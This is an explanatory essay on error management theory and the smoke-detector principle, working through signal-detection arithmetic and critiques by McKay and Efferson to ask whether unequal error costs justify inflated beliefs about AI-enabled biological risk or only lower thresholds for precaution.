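# Error management theory and the smoke-detector principle as a defense of biased threat beliefs

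## What are error management theory and the smoke-detector principle?

Error management theory and the smoke-detector principle are closely related ideas about why people and other animals so often react to dangers that are not there. Both hold that if overlooking a danger does far more harm than reacting to nothing, an animal that often reacts to nothing may survive better than one that makes fewer mistakes overall. Biologists and psychologists developed these ideas in the 1990s and 2000s to explain coughs, fevers, panic attacks and a range of errors in human judgment. Some researchers have since applied the reasoning to public policy, where it can serve to defend beliefs that exaggerate a threat.

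The usual example is mistaking a stick for a snake. *The evolution of error* (Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues, 2013) points out that this mistake is harmless, while mistaking a snake for a stick can be deadly. A hiker who jumps back from a stick because she takes it for a snake has raised a false alarm (a false positive), which is a response to a danger that is absent. If she takes a viper for a stick and walks on, she has made a miss (a false negative), which is a failure to respond to a danger that is present. Both terms also apply to beliefs, so a person can raise a false alarm by believing in a snake that is not there.

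Before she jumps, the hiker has some credence, or degree of belief expressed as a probability, that the shape is a snake. Even if her credence is low, say 5%, jumping can be sensible, because it takes only a moment and a bite could kill her. Her action threshold is the lowest credence at which jumping has a lower expected cost than walking on. An action's expected cost is the sum of the costs of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The threshold falls as the cost asymmetry grows. This asymmetry is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm, with each cost measured against the correct choice.

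A hiker who jumps at forty sticks over a summer and overlooks no snakes shows a behavioral bias, a pattern of choices that produces one kind of error more often than the other. McKay and Efferson (2010) proposed a similar definition in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, based on errors rather than choices. A hiker who jumps at one shape in ten has no behavioral bias in their sense if those shapes were all the snakes she passed.

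A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of credence from what the available evidence supports. Suppose everything the hiker can see and knows about the district supports a 5% credence that the shape is a snake, but hers is 30%. If her credences about snakes are usually too high in this way, she has a cognitive bias. McKay and Efferson's benchmark is a person with Bayesian beliefs, who revises them by the rules of probability as evidence comes in. Someone can be 95% sure that the shape is a stick without having a cognitive bias, if the evidence warrants 95%.

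A hiker who accurately judges how likely a stick is to be a snake, but has a low threshold for jumping, may jump at exactly the same sticks as a hiker who overestimates that likelihood and has a higher threshold. An onlooker therefore cannot tell the two apart from their jumping alone.

### Defenses of the body

The smoke-detector principle came out of medicine. Randolph Nesse, an American psychiatrist, was puzzled that so much suffering looks unnecessary. Pain, cough, fever and anxiety are useful defenses, yet doctors routinely block them with drugs, mostly without harm to the patient, so the body seems to regulate them badly. Nesse writes in *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry* that he thought about the problem for several years before he realized that signal detection theory, the mathematics engineers use to separate a signal from background noise, applied to it. At first he could not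 believe his calculations, which showed that when a defense does little harm, false alarms will vastly outnumber responses to real danger, and that this is the best arrangement available.

Nesse identifies the chapter on defenses in *Why We Get Sick*, his 1994 book with the evolutionary biologist George Williams, as the first clear statement of the principle. He followed it with an article in 2001 and a fuller set of models in 2005. The 2005 article, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses*, uses vomiting as one example. Most food contains some toxin molecules, so a reflex that reacted to the faintest trace would empty the stomach after every meal. A sluggish reflex would expose the body to serious or fatal infection. The best setting lies between the two, and the less harm a lost meal does compared with the illness, the more often a healthy person will vomit unnecessarily.

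Nesse thinks panic works the same way. An impala hears a noise behind a bush, too loud for a mouse but not so loud that it must be a lion. Running uses some energy, but staying may get the impala killed if there is a lion. So it does best to run even when a lion is unlikely, and most of its runs will be unnecessary. Nesse regards a human panic attack as essentially this flight response, triggered when no predator is present.

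According to Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, the principle explains why evolved systems for regulating protective responses often produce false alarms and "apparently excessive responses". Nesse writes that "the overresponsiveness of many defenses is an illusion", a sentence that the security writer Bruce Schneier quotes in *Fear and Overreaction* and applies to animal defenses that look like overreactions. A smoke detector that sounds at burnt toast is working properly, because one that never did so would also stay silent during some fires.

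According to Nesse, much of the suffering that defenses cause is useless on the particular occasion, and doctors can often relieve it safely, although suppressing a cough after surgery can cause pneumonia. He also pointed out that the controls on these defenses evolved in surroundings very unlike modern ones. A difference between the conditions in which a bias evolved and those in which it now operates is called a mismatch. People today rarely meet a carnivore that could kill them, so nearly all panic attacks are false alarms. But sufferers react as though they had escaped a real predator, and each attack makes the next one easier to set off. Some then stay indoors for weeks, which modern life allows.

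### Errors of judgment

In *Error Management Theory*, the psychologists Haselton and Buss (2000) proposed "a new theory of cognitive biases", which they first applied to courtship. The best-known research on such biases, by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, had traced many errors to shortcuts that a mind of limited power uses to save effort. Haselton and Buss proposed that some errors persist because the tendency to make them once helped people reproduce. An ancestral man who wrongly thought that a woman was interested in him lost a little time, but if he wrongly thought that she was not interested, he lost a chance to have children. Selection would then favor men who overestimate women's interest. For a woman judging whether a man would stay with her, the more harmful error was to believe wrongly in his commitment, since she could be left raising a child alone. Haselton and Buss therefore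 predicted that women would underestimate men's commitment.

To test this, Haselton and Buss gave 217 undergraduates statements to rate from 1 to 7, for example that men tend to be afraid of long-term commitments such as marriage. Women's ratings of men's reluctance to commit averaged 4.52, and men's ratings of other men averaged 3.96. The gap is in the predicted direction, but it is weaker evidence of error than it looks because women's ratings were compared with men's opinions of men. Haselton and Buss acknowledge that nobody can measure intentions directly and that both self-reports and third-party reports may be skewed. The study does show that the theory is about beliefs, since the students reported what they thought about men in general and nobody observed how the students behaved.

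In a later chapter, *Biases in Social Judgment*, Haselton and Buss (2003) say the theory predicts a bias when three conditions hold. The judgment must be uncertain, the way people solved the problem must have repeatedly affected their fitness (their success in surviving and leaving offspring), and the two errors, or the two ways of being right, must have had unequal consequences over evolutionary history. Under these conditions, they expect a mind built to reason "adaptively, not truthfully".

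In 2006, Haselton and Nettle's *The Paranoid Optimist* extended the theory to a wider range of cases. It noted that folk wisdom includes both "better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained", and argued that a well-adapted mind would follow each where it fits. Such a mind would be quick to see danger in snakes, hostile strangers, spoiled food and people who might be infectious, but hopeful about its own efforts wherever failure did little harm. The theory predicts a bias toward whichever error was less harmful, so it gives no general reason to exaggerate. In some fields, the less harmful error is to miss something that is there. Haselton and Nettle give the example of science, where researchers usually regard a false discovery as worse than an overlooked one and set their statistical tests accordingly.

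### Responses and beliefs

The two ideas overlap a good deal. Both borrow from signal detection theory, and Haselton and Nettle use the example of a snake and a stick to illustrate the smoke-detector principle within their own theory. Nesse calls error management theory "a related argument" about apparent errors in human cognition.

The smoke-detector principle explains responses such as vomiting, coughing and running away, whereas error management theory is worded as a theory of belief. The smoke-detector principle does not require an animal to misjudge the odds. An impala may judge the chance of a lion correctly and still run from many harmless noises. In error management theory, a man at a party overestimates a woman's interest, and he is mistaken whether or not he ever speaks to her. Nesse describes this error in the courtship research as a possibly adaptive "cognitive distortion", a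 phrase he does not apply to responses such as coughing.

Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Under that definition, the hiker who jumps at a credence of 5% has adopted the belief that there is a snake on the path, even though she thinks it is very probably a stick. McKay and Efferson object that the theory does not properly separate cognitive from behavioral bias. Their objection matters a great deal to anyone who wants to use the theory to defend an inflated estimate, because an estimate is a credence rather than a behavior like jumping.

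### The defense of an exaggerated belief

AI-enabled biological risk is the risk that AI systems help people cause serious harm with biological agents. To judge how large it is, AI companies test their models before release, government bodies such as the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute run their own tests, and independent researchers conduct experiments and review the evidence. These assessments help determine whether a company releases a model, which biology questions the model will refuse, who may use a less restricted version, and what rules governments impose. Underestimating the risk could lead to the release of a system that helps someone start an epidemic, while overestimating it could keep a useful tool from vaccine developers and draw money and attention away from other dangers.

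Described this way, the two errors look about as unequal as a snakebite and a needless jump, so it is easy to recommend the same remedy. Johnson and colleagues, including Haselton, had already extended the reasoning beyond individual minds. They think it applies to problems such as how strong an earthquake a nuclear plant should be able to withstand, and when to act against a state that might be developing nuclear weapons. They also list similar arguments from earlier work. The political scientist Philip Tetlock argued in 1998 that a state makes a better error by overestimating its rivals' aggressive intentions than by assuming they are benign. Stephen Pacala and colleagues argued in 2003 that society's environmental alarms are not sensitive enough, because inaction can cost much more than action. Tetlock's case is the closest to the present one because he was willing to accept an inflated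 estimate.

Some public precautions are hard to justify by this kind of reasoning. Many towns forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although Nesse notes that the chance of a fire truck needing a given hydrant on a given day is below 1 in 100,000. He suspects that the parking lost over decades is worth far more than the easier access, and that the towns would be safer if they installed parking meters there and gave the revenue to the fire department.

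Set out as an argument, the defense of an exaggerated belief about biological risk runs as follows.

1. With many dangers, a miss costs far more than a false alarm.
2. Where such an asymmetry recurs over many generations, evolution answers it with a bias toward false alarms.
3. That bias is adaptive: creatures that have it do better than they would without it.
4. People who assess AI-enabled biological risk face the same asymmetry.
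5. They therefore do well to believe that the risk is greater than the evidence shows.

The argument could fail at several points. It starts from a calculation, set out in the next section, of how frequent false alarms can be the best policy when a missed threat does more harm than a false alarm. "Bias" could then mean either a distorted credence or just a low threshold for action. The argument's conclusion is about what to believe, so it matters which of these the difference in harm calls for. If the defense needs a distorted credence, it must also explain when a distorted belief can do better than an accurate one. Finally, experiments must test whether people actually hold inflated beliefs about threats.

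Applying the evolutionary account to assessors raises further problems, which come before the question of what the evolutionary argument licenses. Whether someone is justified in holding a belief that helped her ancestors survive is a question for philosophy. Testing the claim that assessors face the same asymmetry requires comparing their working conditions with the conditions that favor bias, including any mismatch between ancestral and modern environments. Finally, an institution, unlike an animal, can write down probabilities and losses and weigh them openly, which may make the bias unnecessary.

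## How do unequal costs make frequent false alarms the best policy?

### The threshold rule

In his 2018 article, Nesse compares running from a possible lion with staying put. He assumes that running burns 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, that an attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories, and that running gives complete protection.

Let p be an impala's credence that the noise came from a lion. If the impala runs, it loses 100 calories for certain. If it stays, its expected loss is 10,000 × p. Running is cheaper whenever 10,000 × p exceeds 100, so the impala should run whenever p is above 1%. More generally, if CR is the cost of responding and CD is the cost of a danger that meets no response, an animal should respond when

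p > CR / CD

The same threshold can be worked out from the cost asymmetry, which McKay and Efferson call z. A false alarm costs the impala 100 calories more than staying would have. A miss costs it 9,900 more than running would have, because even an impala that correctly runs from a lion spends 100. So z is 9,900 divided by 100, or 99. If one false alarm counts as one unit of cost, running has an expected cost of (1 − p) and staying has an expected cost of p × z. Running is better when p × z is greater than 1 − p, which rearranges to

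p > 1 / (1 + z)

With z at 99 this is 1/100, the same 1% as before. The two formulas agree because CD / CR always equals 1 + z when protection is complete.

| Cost asymmetry (z) | Action threshold | False alarms per real danger, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 33% | 2 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.99% | 100 |

The threshold falls by 41 percentage points as z goes from 1 to 10, but by only 8 more as z goes from 10 to 100. McKay and Efferson conclude that a large change in behavior does not usually require a dramatic asymmetry. That is right for moderately likely dangers, but the last few points matter a good deal for rare ones. For example, a 2% chance of danger calls for a response when z is 100 but not when z is 10.

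McKay and Efferson also allow for an animal that sometimes picks the worse option, which needs a stronger belief before it responds reliably. With the settings used in their graph, its credence must be about 1.7 times the threshold for it to respond nine times out of ten.

Few defenses protect completely. *What's Your Law?* (Nesse, 2004) generalizes the rule by comparing the cost of a defense with the harm it is expected to prevent. If running only halved the damage from a lion, it would save 5,000 calories instead of 10,000, and the threshold would double to 2%. If running made no difference, the impala should never run, however deadly the lion. A severe danger therefore justifies a low threshold only if the response works.

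Other defenses, such as fever, vary in strength. For these, Nesse's rule is to increase the defense until a little more would cost more than the harm it prevented. The body cannot hit that point exactly, and undershooting may cost more or less than overshooting. Nesse plotted an example in 2005 in which a defense three units too weak adds about five times as much cost as one three units too strong, so it is best to aim somewhat high. For fever it can be better to aim low, because above a certain temperature seizures become likely and the cost of more fever rises sharply.

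### How many alarms are false?

Nesse (2018) writes that with a threshold of 1%, "99% of responses will be false alarms". This is true of responses to noises that only just reach the threshold, where the chance of a lion is exactly 1%. Many noises are louder and more likely to come from a lion, so false alarms make up less than 99% of all the animal's responses.

An example shows how much lower it can be. Suppose that lions make 1% of the noises an impala hears and harmless animals make the rest. The loudness of each group's noises follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), and both distributions have the same spread. Measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, harmless noises average 0 and lion noises average 2. The two curves overlap, so some lion noises are quieter than some harmless ones.

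The impala needs a cut-off, a loudness above which it runs. Lions make 1% of the noises, so before the impala considers loudness, its credence in a lion is 1%, the same as its action threshold. It should therefore run from any noise loud enough to be even slight evidence of a lion. A loudness of 1, halfway between the two averages, is evidence for neither explanation, so the best cut-off is 1.

The standard formula gives the same answer. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, state it using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a dangerous animal would make a noise of a given loudness divided by the probability that a harmless one would. At the best cut-off, this ratio equals the odds against danger divided by the cost asymmetry. Here the odds are 99 to 1 and the asymmetry is 99, so the ratio is 1.

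With its cut-off at 1, the impala runs from 84% of lions and 16% of harmless noises. Out of 10,000 noises, 100 come from lions and 9,900 are harmless. The impala runs 1,655 times, and a lion is there 84 of those times, so about 95% of its alarms are false.

The difference between 95% and 99% comes from the louder noises. A lion causes 1% of noises at a loudness of 1, about 7% at 2, and about 36% at 3. The average rate of false alarms can be at most 99%, and only if every response is to a noise right at the threshold. If an impala ran from noises of varying loudness and found no lion 99% of the time, it would be running too readily, since some of those noises must have carried a risk below 1%. A very high rate of false alarms can therefore mean that an alarm is badly set, even when misses do great harm.

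Nesse worded the point more carefully in 2005, when he supposed that fleeing used 300 kilocalories and an attack did harm equivalent to 300,000. He wrote that 999 of 1,000 flights "at this response threshold" would be false alarms. He also calculated averages over all responses, keeping the ratio of 1,000 to 1 and setting the signals from danger and from noise two standard deviations apart. False alarms would make up half of all responses if danger and noise were equally common, and 89% if only 10% of the signals came from danger.

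Each row below shows what happens to an impala over 10,000 noises under one policy, with Nesse's calorie costs.

| Policy | Times it runs | False alarms | Misses | Calories lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never run | 0 | 0 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Always run | 10,000 | 9,900 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Cut-off with the fewest errors (3.3) | 15 | 5 | 90 | 904,000 |
| Cut-off with the lowest cost (1) | 1,655 | 1,571 | 16 | 324,000 |

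An impala that tries to be right as often as possible makes 95 mistakes, but nearly all of them are failures to run from a lion. The impala with the lower cut-off makes 1,587 mistakes but loses about a third as many calories.

The impala never misjudges the odds in this example. When its credence in a lion is 1%, there is a lion 1% of the time, and when its credence is 36%, there is a lion 36% of the time. McKay and Efferson make the same point with the actor George Clooney. They imagine that he will approach a woman if he thinks there is at least a 1% chance that she is interested, and that he knows 2% of women are. He therefore approaches every woman he meets and fails 98% of the time, which looks absurd from outside even though his beliefs are accurate.

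A good response can rest on a very weak credence. Haselton and Nettle imagine a place where sticks outnumber snakes nine to one and a miss does fifty times as much harm as a false alarm. They calculate that a person there should treat a shape as a snake even when a stick is "over five times more likely" given the evidence. That ratio measures only how strongly the look of the shape favors a stick. Since sticks were already nine times as common as snakes, the shape is about fifty times as likely to be a stick. The person should still step back, even though their credence that it is a snake is only about 2%.

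### Sharper senses

Suppose the impala's hearing improves, so that lions average 3 on the loudness scale and harmless noises still average 0. The best cut-off moves to 1.5. The impala now runs from 93% of lions and only 7% of harmless noises, and about one alarm in eight is real. Over 10,000 noises it loses 142,000 calories instead of 324,000, not counting the energy the better hearing uses.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, whereas better hearing reduces both. In his 2018 article, Nesse notes that more information allows fewer false alarms with no loss of safety. In 2005, he doubled the distance between the signals in his example of a 10% danger and described the result as only a little better, since false alarms fell from 89% of responses to 65%. But his formula implies a larger gain, because the share of harmless signals that set off a response falls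 from 91% to about 21%.

Sharp senses use energy, so an animal has to trade them off against other needs. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths (2024), in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, built a model in which the senses and the cut-off evolve together. They illustrate it with the jellyfish *Aglantha digitale*, which swims off fast when a touch suggests a predator. Each animal in the model inherits two traits, discrimination and bias. Discrimination is the distance between the average signal when a predator is there and the average when none is. Bias is how far the animal's cut-off lies from the midpoint between those averages. Discrimination uses energy all the time, even if no predator ever comes.

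In this model, the best bias depends on the difference between the costs of the two errors, and the best investment in discrimination depends on their sum. Each cost is weighted by how often the situation arises, and further increases in cost have less and less effect. A deadlier predator increases both the difference and the sum, so the animal should become jumpier and develop better senses.

"Bias" has an unusual meaning here. In the impala example, the rarity of lions exactly offsets the greater cost of a miss, because 1% of 9,900 calories and 99% of 100 calories both equal 99 calories. The impala's cut-off is therefore at the midpoint, so Turner and colleagues would call it impartial, even though it raises about a hundred false alarms for every miss.

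If lions become ten times as deadly and the impala's hearing cannot improve, its best cut-off drops so far that it runs from 56% of harmless noises instead of 16%. Suppose instead that the impala can improve its hearing, that each unit of separation takes the same investment, and that a separation of 2 was the best choice before lions became deadlier. By the equations of Turner and colleagues, the best separation then rises to about 3.4. The impala runs from 99% of lions instead of 84%, and still runs from only 16% of harmless noises. In their model, the best rate of false alarms depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much investment better senses take, not on how deadly the predator is.

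But high stakes do not always favor better senses. Turner and colleagues compare animals that respond to signals with animals that ignore them and stay permanently defended, as poisonous animals do. If a predator becomes deadlier while an animal's senses are still poor, evolution can favor permanent defense, and the ability to detect the predator may disappear. If the senses are already good, evolution improves them further. Turner and colleagues point to mosquitoes that specialize in biting people, which detect human odor reliably and also attack very readily when they smell it, though this example fits the model without testing it.

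Pooling information, like sharpening the senses, can make a bias less useful. In the simulation reported in *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* (2022), individuals who decided alone or in small cooperative groups evolved a bias toward false alarms when misses were more harmful. Large cooperative groups evolved almost no bias, even when one error was much more harmful than the other. They already detected most dangers and dismissed most harmless signals, so a bias would have helped them little.

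### What the result assumes

The result depends on four conditions, which an institution that assesses biological risk may or may not meet. One is that the burden of responding is small compared with the harm it prevents. Another is that this burden stays small when the response is repeated, since the best policy uses it often. In the worked example, the impala loses about 157,000 calories to false alarms and about 159,000 to misses, so about half of its losses come from running when there was no lion.

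Frequent false alarms are the best policy only if the signal is uncertain, which is also one of Haselton and Buss's conditions for a bias. An impala that could see through the bush would run only when a lion was there, so it would have no false alarms.

Setting the best threshold requires knowing the costs, unless a process such as natural selection has set it as though they were known. Impalas don't know what a lion attack costs in calories, but those that ran too rarely or too often left fewer offspring. Researchers have to estimate the quantities themselves. In 2005 Nesse reported that he had found no data on how much the signals of danger and noise overlap for any biological defense, and he thought the cost of failing to flee would be hard to estimate. The calculations show which policy is best for a given set of numbers, but the numbers in the examples are invented. If a missed danger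 is 10 times as costly as a false alarm and someone takes it to be 100 times as costly, they will respond to dangers about a ninth as likely as the least likely danger that warrants a response.

Finally, the argument requires many encounters, because the policy is best only on average. A single impala may still stay put and meet a lion. Selection works on whole populations over many generations, so evolution depends on the average outcome.

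Repeated encounters also complicate the standard formula, which treats each decision as the only one. Trimmer and colleagues modeled an animal that uses one unit of its reserves in every period and gains two if it forages. It starves if its reserves reach zero, dies if it forages when a predator is present, and can reproduce once it has saved ten units. When predators are present 10% of the time and the animal has five units, a needless flight lowers its chance of reproducing from 90% to 86%. Failing to flee from a real predator lowers it from 86% to zero, a loss about 18 times as large.

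Trimmer and colleagues found that as predators became more common, the animal in their model did best to wait for a stronger signal before fleeing. Under the standard formula, it should instead flee more readily. Each flight used up reserves that the animal would have to replace later, when the danger would be just as great, and an animal that fled from every suspicious noise would starve. The standard result returned when the danger was likely to pass soon, or when fleeing did not use up reserves.

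## Do unequal costs call for a biased belief, or only for a lower threshold for acting?

The impala that lost the fewest calories had a low threshold for running and never overestimated the chance of a lion. But proponents of error management theory present it as a theory of belief, and it must be one if it is to justify an inflated risk estimate. McKay and Efferson, who admired the theory, asked whether its arguments support anything more than a low threshold. They complained that its proponents had been vague about what they meant by "bias".

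### Four senses of bias

McKay and Efferson distinguish four senses of "bias", two for behavior and two for belief, and call one sense in each pair trivial and the other interesting. Their main example is a man in a singles bar. Suppose he meets 100 women, 80 of whom would welcome an approach, and he has no way to tell which ones.

A trivial behavioral bias is any tendency to do one thing more often than another. A man who could approach 100 women has this bias if he approaches 70 of them, but not if he approaches 50.

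A behavioral bias can be trivial, meaning that someone chooses one action more often than the other, or interesting, meaning that he makes one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose a man meets 100 women, 80 of whom are interested in him. He can err by approaching a woman who isn't interested and being rejected, or by not approaching one who is and missing an opportunity. If he approaches 50 at random, he will be rejected about 10 times and miss about 40 opportunities. He has no trivial bias, but most of his errors are missed opportunities. If he approaches 70 at random, he will be rejected about 14 times and miss about 24 opportunities, so most of his errors are still failures to approach even though he now approaches more often than not.

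A trivial cognitive bias is any credence that favors one possibility over another, which here means any credence other than 50%. The man should have one, because the evidence supports a credence of 80%. Everybody has such biases. One of the article's examples is thinking it unlikely that a talking horse will be the next Pope.

An "interesting" cognitive bias is a bias in the familiar sense, a systematic departure from Bayesian credences. The man has this kind of bias if he is 95% sure of success with woman after woman. He also has it if he is always 50% sure, even though a 50% credence has no "trivial" bias.

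Without those adjectives, "behavioral bias" and "cognitive bias" still mean the interesting kinds. Clooney has a behavioral bias but no cognitive bias when he approaches every woman he meets while judging his chances accurately.

### What it means to adopt a belief

Haselton and Nettle first distinguish belief from behavior. They describe the two errors a person can make in adopting a belief, then add that "the same framework applies to actions". On the next page they introduce a mathematical model of whether a person forms the belief that there is a snake in the grass. There they drop the distinction by defining adopting a belief as behaving or reasoning as if it were true.

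Under that definition, a result about stepping back counts as a result about believing. The model calculates how much evidence a person should need before adopting the belief, but the costs in the snake example all come from what she does, so a belief that never affected her movements would have no cost. Haselton and Nettle conclude that it is far better "to see a snake where there is only a stick" than to make the opposite mistake, but their calculation shows only that stepping back from a stick is far better than staying beside a snake. The words "or reasoning" bring the definition closer to what most people mean by belief, but the model does not separate reasoning from behaving.

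Some of their evidence has the same ambiguity. Haselton and Nettle report that people keep their distance from AIDS patients even though they understand that mere contact does not transmit the disease. They also describe an experiment by Paul Rozin and colleagues in which participants watched an experimenter fill two bottles from the same box of sugar, then preferred the bottle labeled "table sugar" to the one labeled "NOT sodium cyanide". McKay and Dennett (2009) discuss similar experiments by Rozin in *The evolution of misbelief* and deny that such reluctance shows a belief in contamination. They describe it as "alief", the philosopher Tamar Gendler's word for an automatic, belief-like state that can trigger behavior that the person's actual beliefs do not support.

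Haselton and Nettle's baseline for measuring bias raises a further difficulty. They call a decision unbiased if a person adopts a belief whenever the evidence is more probable if the belief is true than if it is false. McKay and Efferson point out that this is correct only when the two possibilities were equally likely to begin with, an assumption that Haselton and Nettle state but that rarely holds. McKay and Efferson imagine an airport guard who thinks that 99% of terrorists and 20% of other travelers wear a certain kind of clothing. If he follows the supposedly unbiased rule, he will screen everyone who wears it, and nearly all of them will be innocent. Even if one traveler in ten were a terrorist, a wild overestimate, a passenger in such clothing would have only about a 35% chance of being one.

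### Several ways to become jumpier

An onlooker who cannot tell a low threshold from an inflated credence has a further problem, because the threshold itself depends on what a person believes about the costs. Suppose a hiker does not know whether the snakes in a district are venomous. If they are harmless, overlooking one costs no more than a needless jump. If they are venomous, it costs z times as much. Let p be her credence that a shape is a snake and q her confidence that the snakes are venomous, so that the cost asymmetry applies. On average she should expect an asymmetry of 1 + q(z − 1). Putting this into the threshold rule, she should jump when

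p > 1 / (2 + q(z − 1))

This is the model McKay and Efferson use, without the randomness they add to each choice. The numbers below are invented.

| Change in the hiker | Credence in a snake (p) | Cost asymmetry if venomous (z) | Confidence that it applies (q) | Action threshold | Does she jump? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 21 | 50% | 8.3% | No |
| Higher credence in a snake | 10% | 21 | 50% | 8.3% | Yes |
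| Higher estimate of the asymmetry | 5% | 41 | 50% | 4.5% | Yes |
| More confidence that it applies | 5% | 21 | 95% | 4.8% | Yes |
| Lower credence, with both others higher | 2% | 101 | 90% | 1.1% | Yes |

In the last row, the hiker has become less inclined to believe there is a snake, but she still jumps. In the full model, the probability of jumping rises with each of the three quantities, so infinitely many combinations of changes would make her more likely to jump. McKay and Efferson conclude that behavior leaves the underlying cognition "radically underdetermined", meaning that too many explanations fit the same facts to tell which one is right.

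Even if the onlooker could establish that her credence had risen from 5% to 10%, this would not show a cognitive bias. She may have heard that somebody saw a viper on the path that morning, in which case 10% could be what the evidence supports.

The impala example shows how a distorted belief can have the same effect as a low threshold. With a threshold of 1%, the impala runs when the odds of a lion are higher than 1 to 99. If it instead multiplied the odds by 99 and ran whenever a lion then seemed more likely than not, it would run from the same noises. Johnson and colleagues describe a similar equivalence in Johnson and James Fowler's 2011 model of overconfidence. Overconfident competitors in that model behave like fully informed, rational ones who add a certain risk premium to every decision.

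An impala that both inflated the odds of a lion and used the low threshold would correct for the unequal costs twice. It would run whenever the true odds were better than about 1 to 9,800. In the worked example from the previous section, it would run from 90% of harmless noises and lose about 904,000 calories over 10,000 noises, the same amount as the impala that ignored the unequal costs and tried to be right as often as possible.

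One way to tell a biased belief from a low threshold for acting is to make the two errors equally bad. McKay and Dennett borrow an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure it is empty, because looking takes only a moment and a car could kill them. If they had to bet their lives on whether a car was coming, they might well bet it was not. A wrong bet would be fatal either way, so their choice would show which they thought more likely.

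Making the costs of errors equal is not always enough to show that a belief is biased. In a 2009 experiment by Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett, participants searched for items such as fruit on a computer and predicted whether each attempt would succeed. They earned the same amount for every correct prediction. They tended to predict streaks, although the outcomes were as random as coin tosses. McKay and Efferson find this suggestive but not conclusive, because a participant who knew that the outcomes were random could have predicted streaks without earning less on average. McKay and Efferson propose telling participants in advance that there will be 50 successes and 50 failures in random order. If the first two attempts succeed, the chance that the next one will is 48 in 98, so a participant who still predicts success because of a false belief in streaks will earn less on average.

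### Expected utility, or a further premise

Error management theory therefore faces a dilemma. Its claim may be only that people and animals should behave in ways that make the less costly error more often. McKay and Efferson find that claim persuasive, but it already follows from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944. Under that theory, a person should weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the action with the highest total. The impala's threshold rule is an example. Evolution might then explain how animals came to have low thresholds, but it would give nobody a reason to believe anything the evidence does not support.

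The theory may instead be the more original claim that a distorted belief is itself adaptive because it produces cautious behavior. Unequal costs alone cannot establish this. An impala with an accurate credence and the right threshold already runs whenever running is better on average. Raising its credence will either leave its choice unchanged or make it run when staying would have been better on average, so the distortion can help only if the impala is getting something else wrong.

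McKay and Efferson illustrate this with an example from Haselton and Nettle, a listener judging when an approaching object will arrive. Haselton and Nettle argue that it is better to expect the object too early than too late. That is true, but it is better still to expect it at the right time and move early. Suppose a rock will land in four seconds and dodging it takes one. A listener who knows this can start dodging after two seconds and have a second to spare, while still believing correctly that the rock will land at four. But if listeners can't judge the time accurately, those who tend to expect the rock too early should do better than those who tend to expect it too late or whose errors have no pattern.

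The claim about belief therefore needs a further premise, that some constraint prevents people from forming accurate beliefs. For example, accurate beliefs might require more brain tissue than they are worth. McKay and Efferson call this premise crucial and note that Haselton and Nettle do not mention it.

Readers can easily miss the need for this premise when an argument compares exaggeration only with understatement. Johnson and colleagues observe that when the likely benefits of an action exceed its costs, someone who overestimates the chance of success will still make the right decision, whereas someone who underestimates it will make the wrong one. An accurate estimate would also lead to the right decision. Philip Tetlock's argument about hostile states, as Johnson and colleagues summarize it, also leaves out the accurate estimate. A state could correctly judge an attack to be unlikely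 and still arm itself because an attack would be so destructive.

The same objection applies to the defense of an exaggerated belief about biological risk. If the adaptive bias is in behavior, it supports only taking precautions while still believing the risk is small. Justifying the exaggerated belief also requires showing that the assessors cannot form, or cannot use, an accurate estimate.

### The cough and the seatbelt

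Coughing involves no belief. McKay and Efferson accept that frequent needless coughing is probably a behavioral bias, but they see no need to assume that the body distorts information about the danger, because an easily triggered reflex would produce the same coughs. Their critique is therefore compatible with Nesse's explanation of coughing, but it means that coughing is not evidence that evolution favors inflated beliefs.

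A driver who fastens her seatbelt can have a perfectly accurate belief about the danger. Suppose she expects to live another forty years, or about 1.26 billion seconds, and puts the chance that a short trip without a belt will kill her at 1 in 10 million. If she thinks a belt would halve that chance, fastening it saves her an average of 63 seconds of life and takes perhaps three seconds. She therefore has an excellent reason to fasten it even if she is almost certain of arriving safely, and she may do so tens of thousands of times without ever needing it.

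If the driver thought a crash was likely, she would probably cancel the trip, not just fasten her belt. Each precaution has its own threshold, which is very low for a belt and much higher for staying at home. A low threshold for the belt affects only whether she wears it, whereas overestimating the chance of a crash would affect every decision that depends on that chance.

McKay and Dennett call habits like hers "cautious action policies", meaning policies of doing something whenever in doubt. A needless look before crossing a road is a false alarm in behavior, but it involves no false belief. They say that the person who looks believes that a car *might* be coming, and that an empty road does not make this belief false.

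### Evolved minds and ideal reasoners

Error management theorists can reply that their theory has always been about evolved minds, not ideal reasoners. In 2000, Haselton and Buss described it as a theory of "psychological mechanisms" that natural selection had biased. Three years later, they argued that finding a bias does not prove a flaw, because a critic must first know which problems the mechanism evolved to solve. *Reversing figure and ground in the rationality debate*, by DeKay, Haselton and Kirkpatrick, similarly held that human minds evolved to make inferences that were "adaptive, not normatively logical". On this view, it hardly matters that a perfect Bayesian would have no use for distorted beliefs, because the minds that natural selection shaped were never perfectly Bayesian.

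Johnson and colleagues, who include Haselton, develop the reply and discuss behavioral and cognitive biases separately. They agree that anyone who could accurately estimate the costs and probabilities could manage errors with cautious-action policies. They also accept that the advantage of acting as if a car is coming does not show what makes people act that way. But they argue that brains cannot keep track of all the relevant probabilities and costs. They add that natural selection is imperfect and may favor a distorted belief because it uses fewer resources, is quicker or is easier to evolve than a cautious policy.

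They also suggest why researchers had used "bias" in different ways. Biologists tend to ask what a behavior is for, while psychologists tend to ask which mental process produces it. A biologist who wants to know why animals flee so often can leave out the animals' beliefs. Kevin Foster and Hanna Kokko did so deliberately in their 2009 model of superstitious behavior, in which animals respond to signs that have little or no connection with danger.

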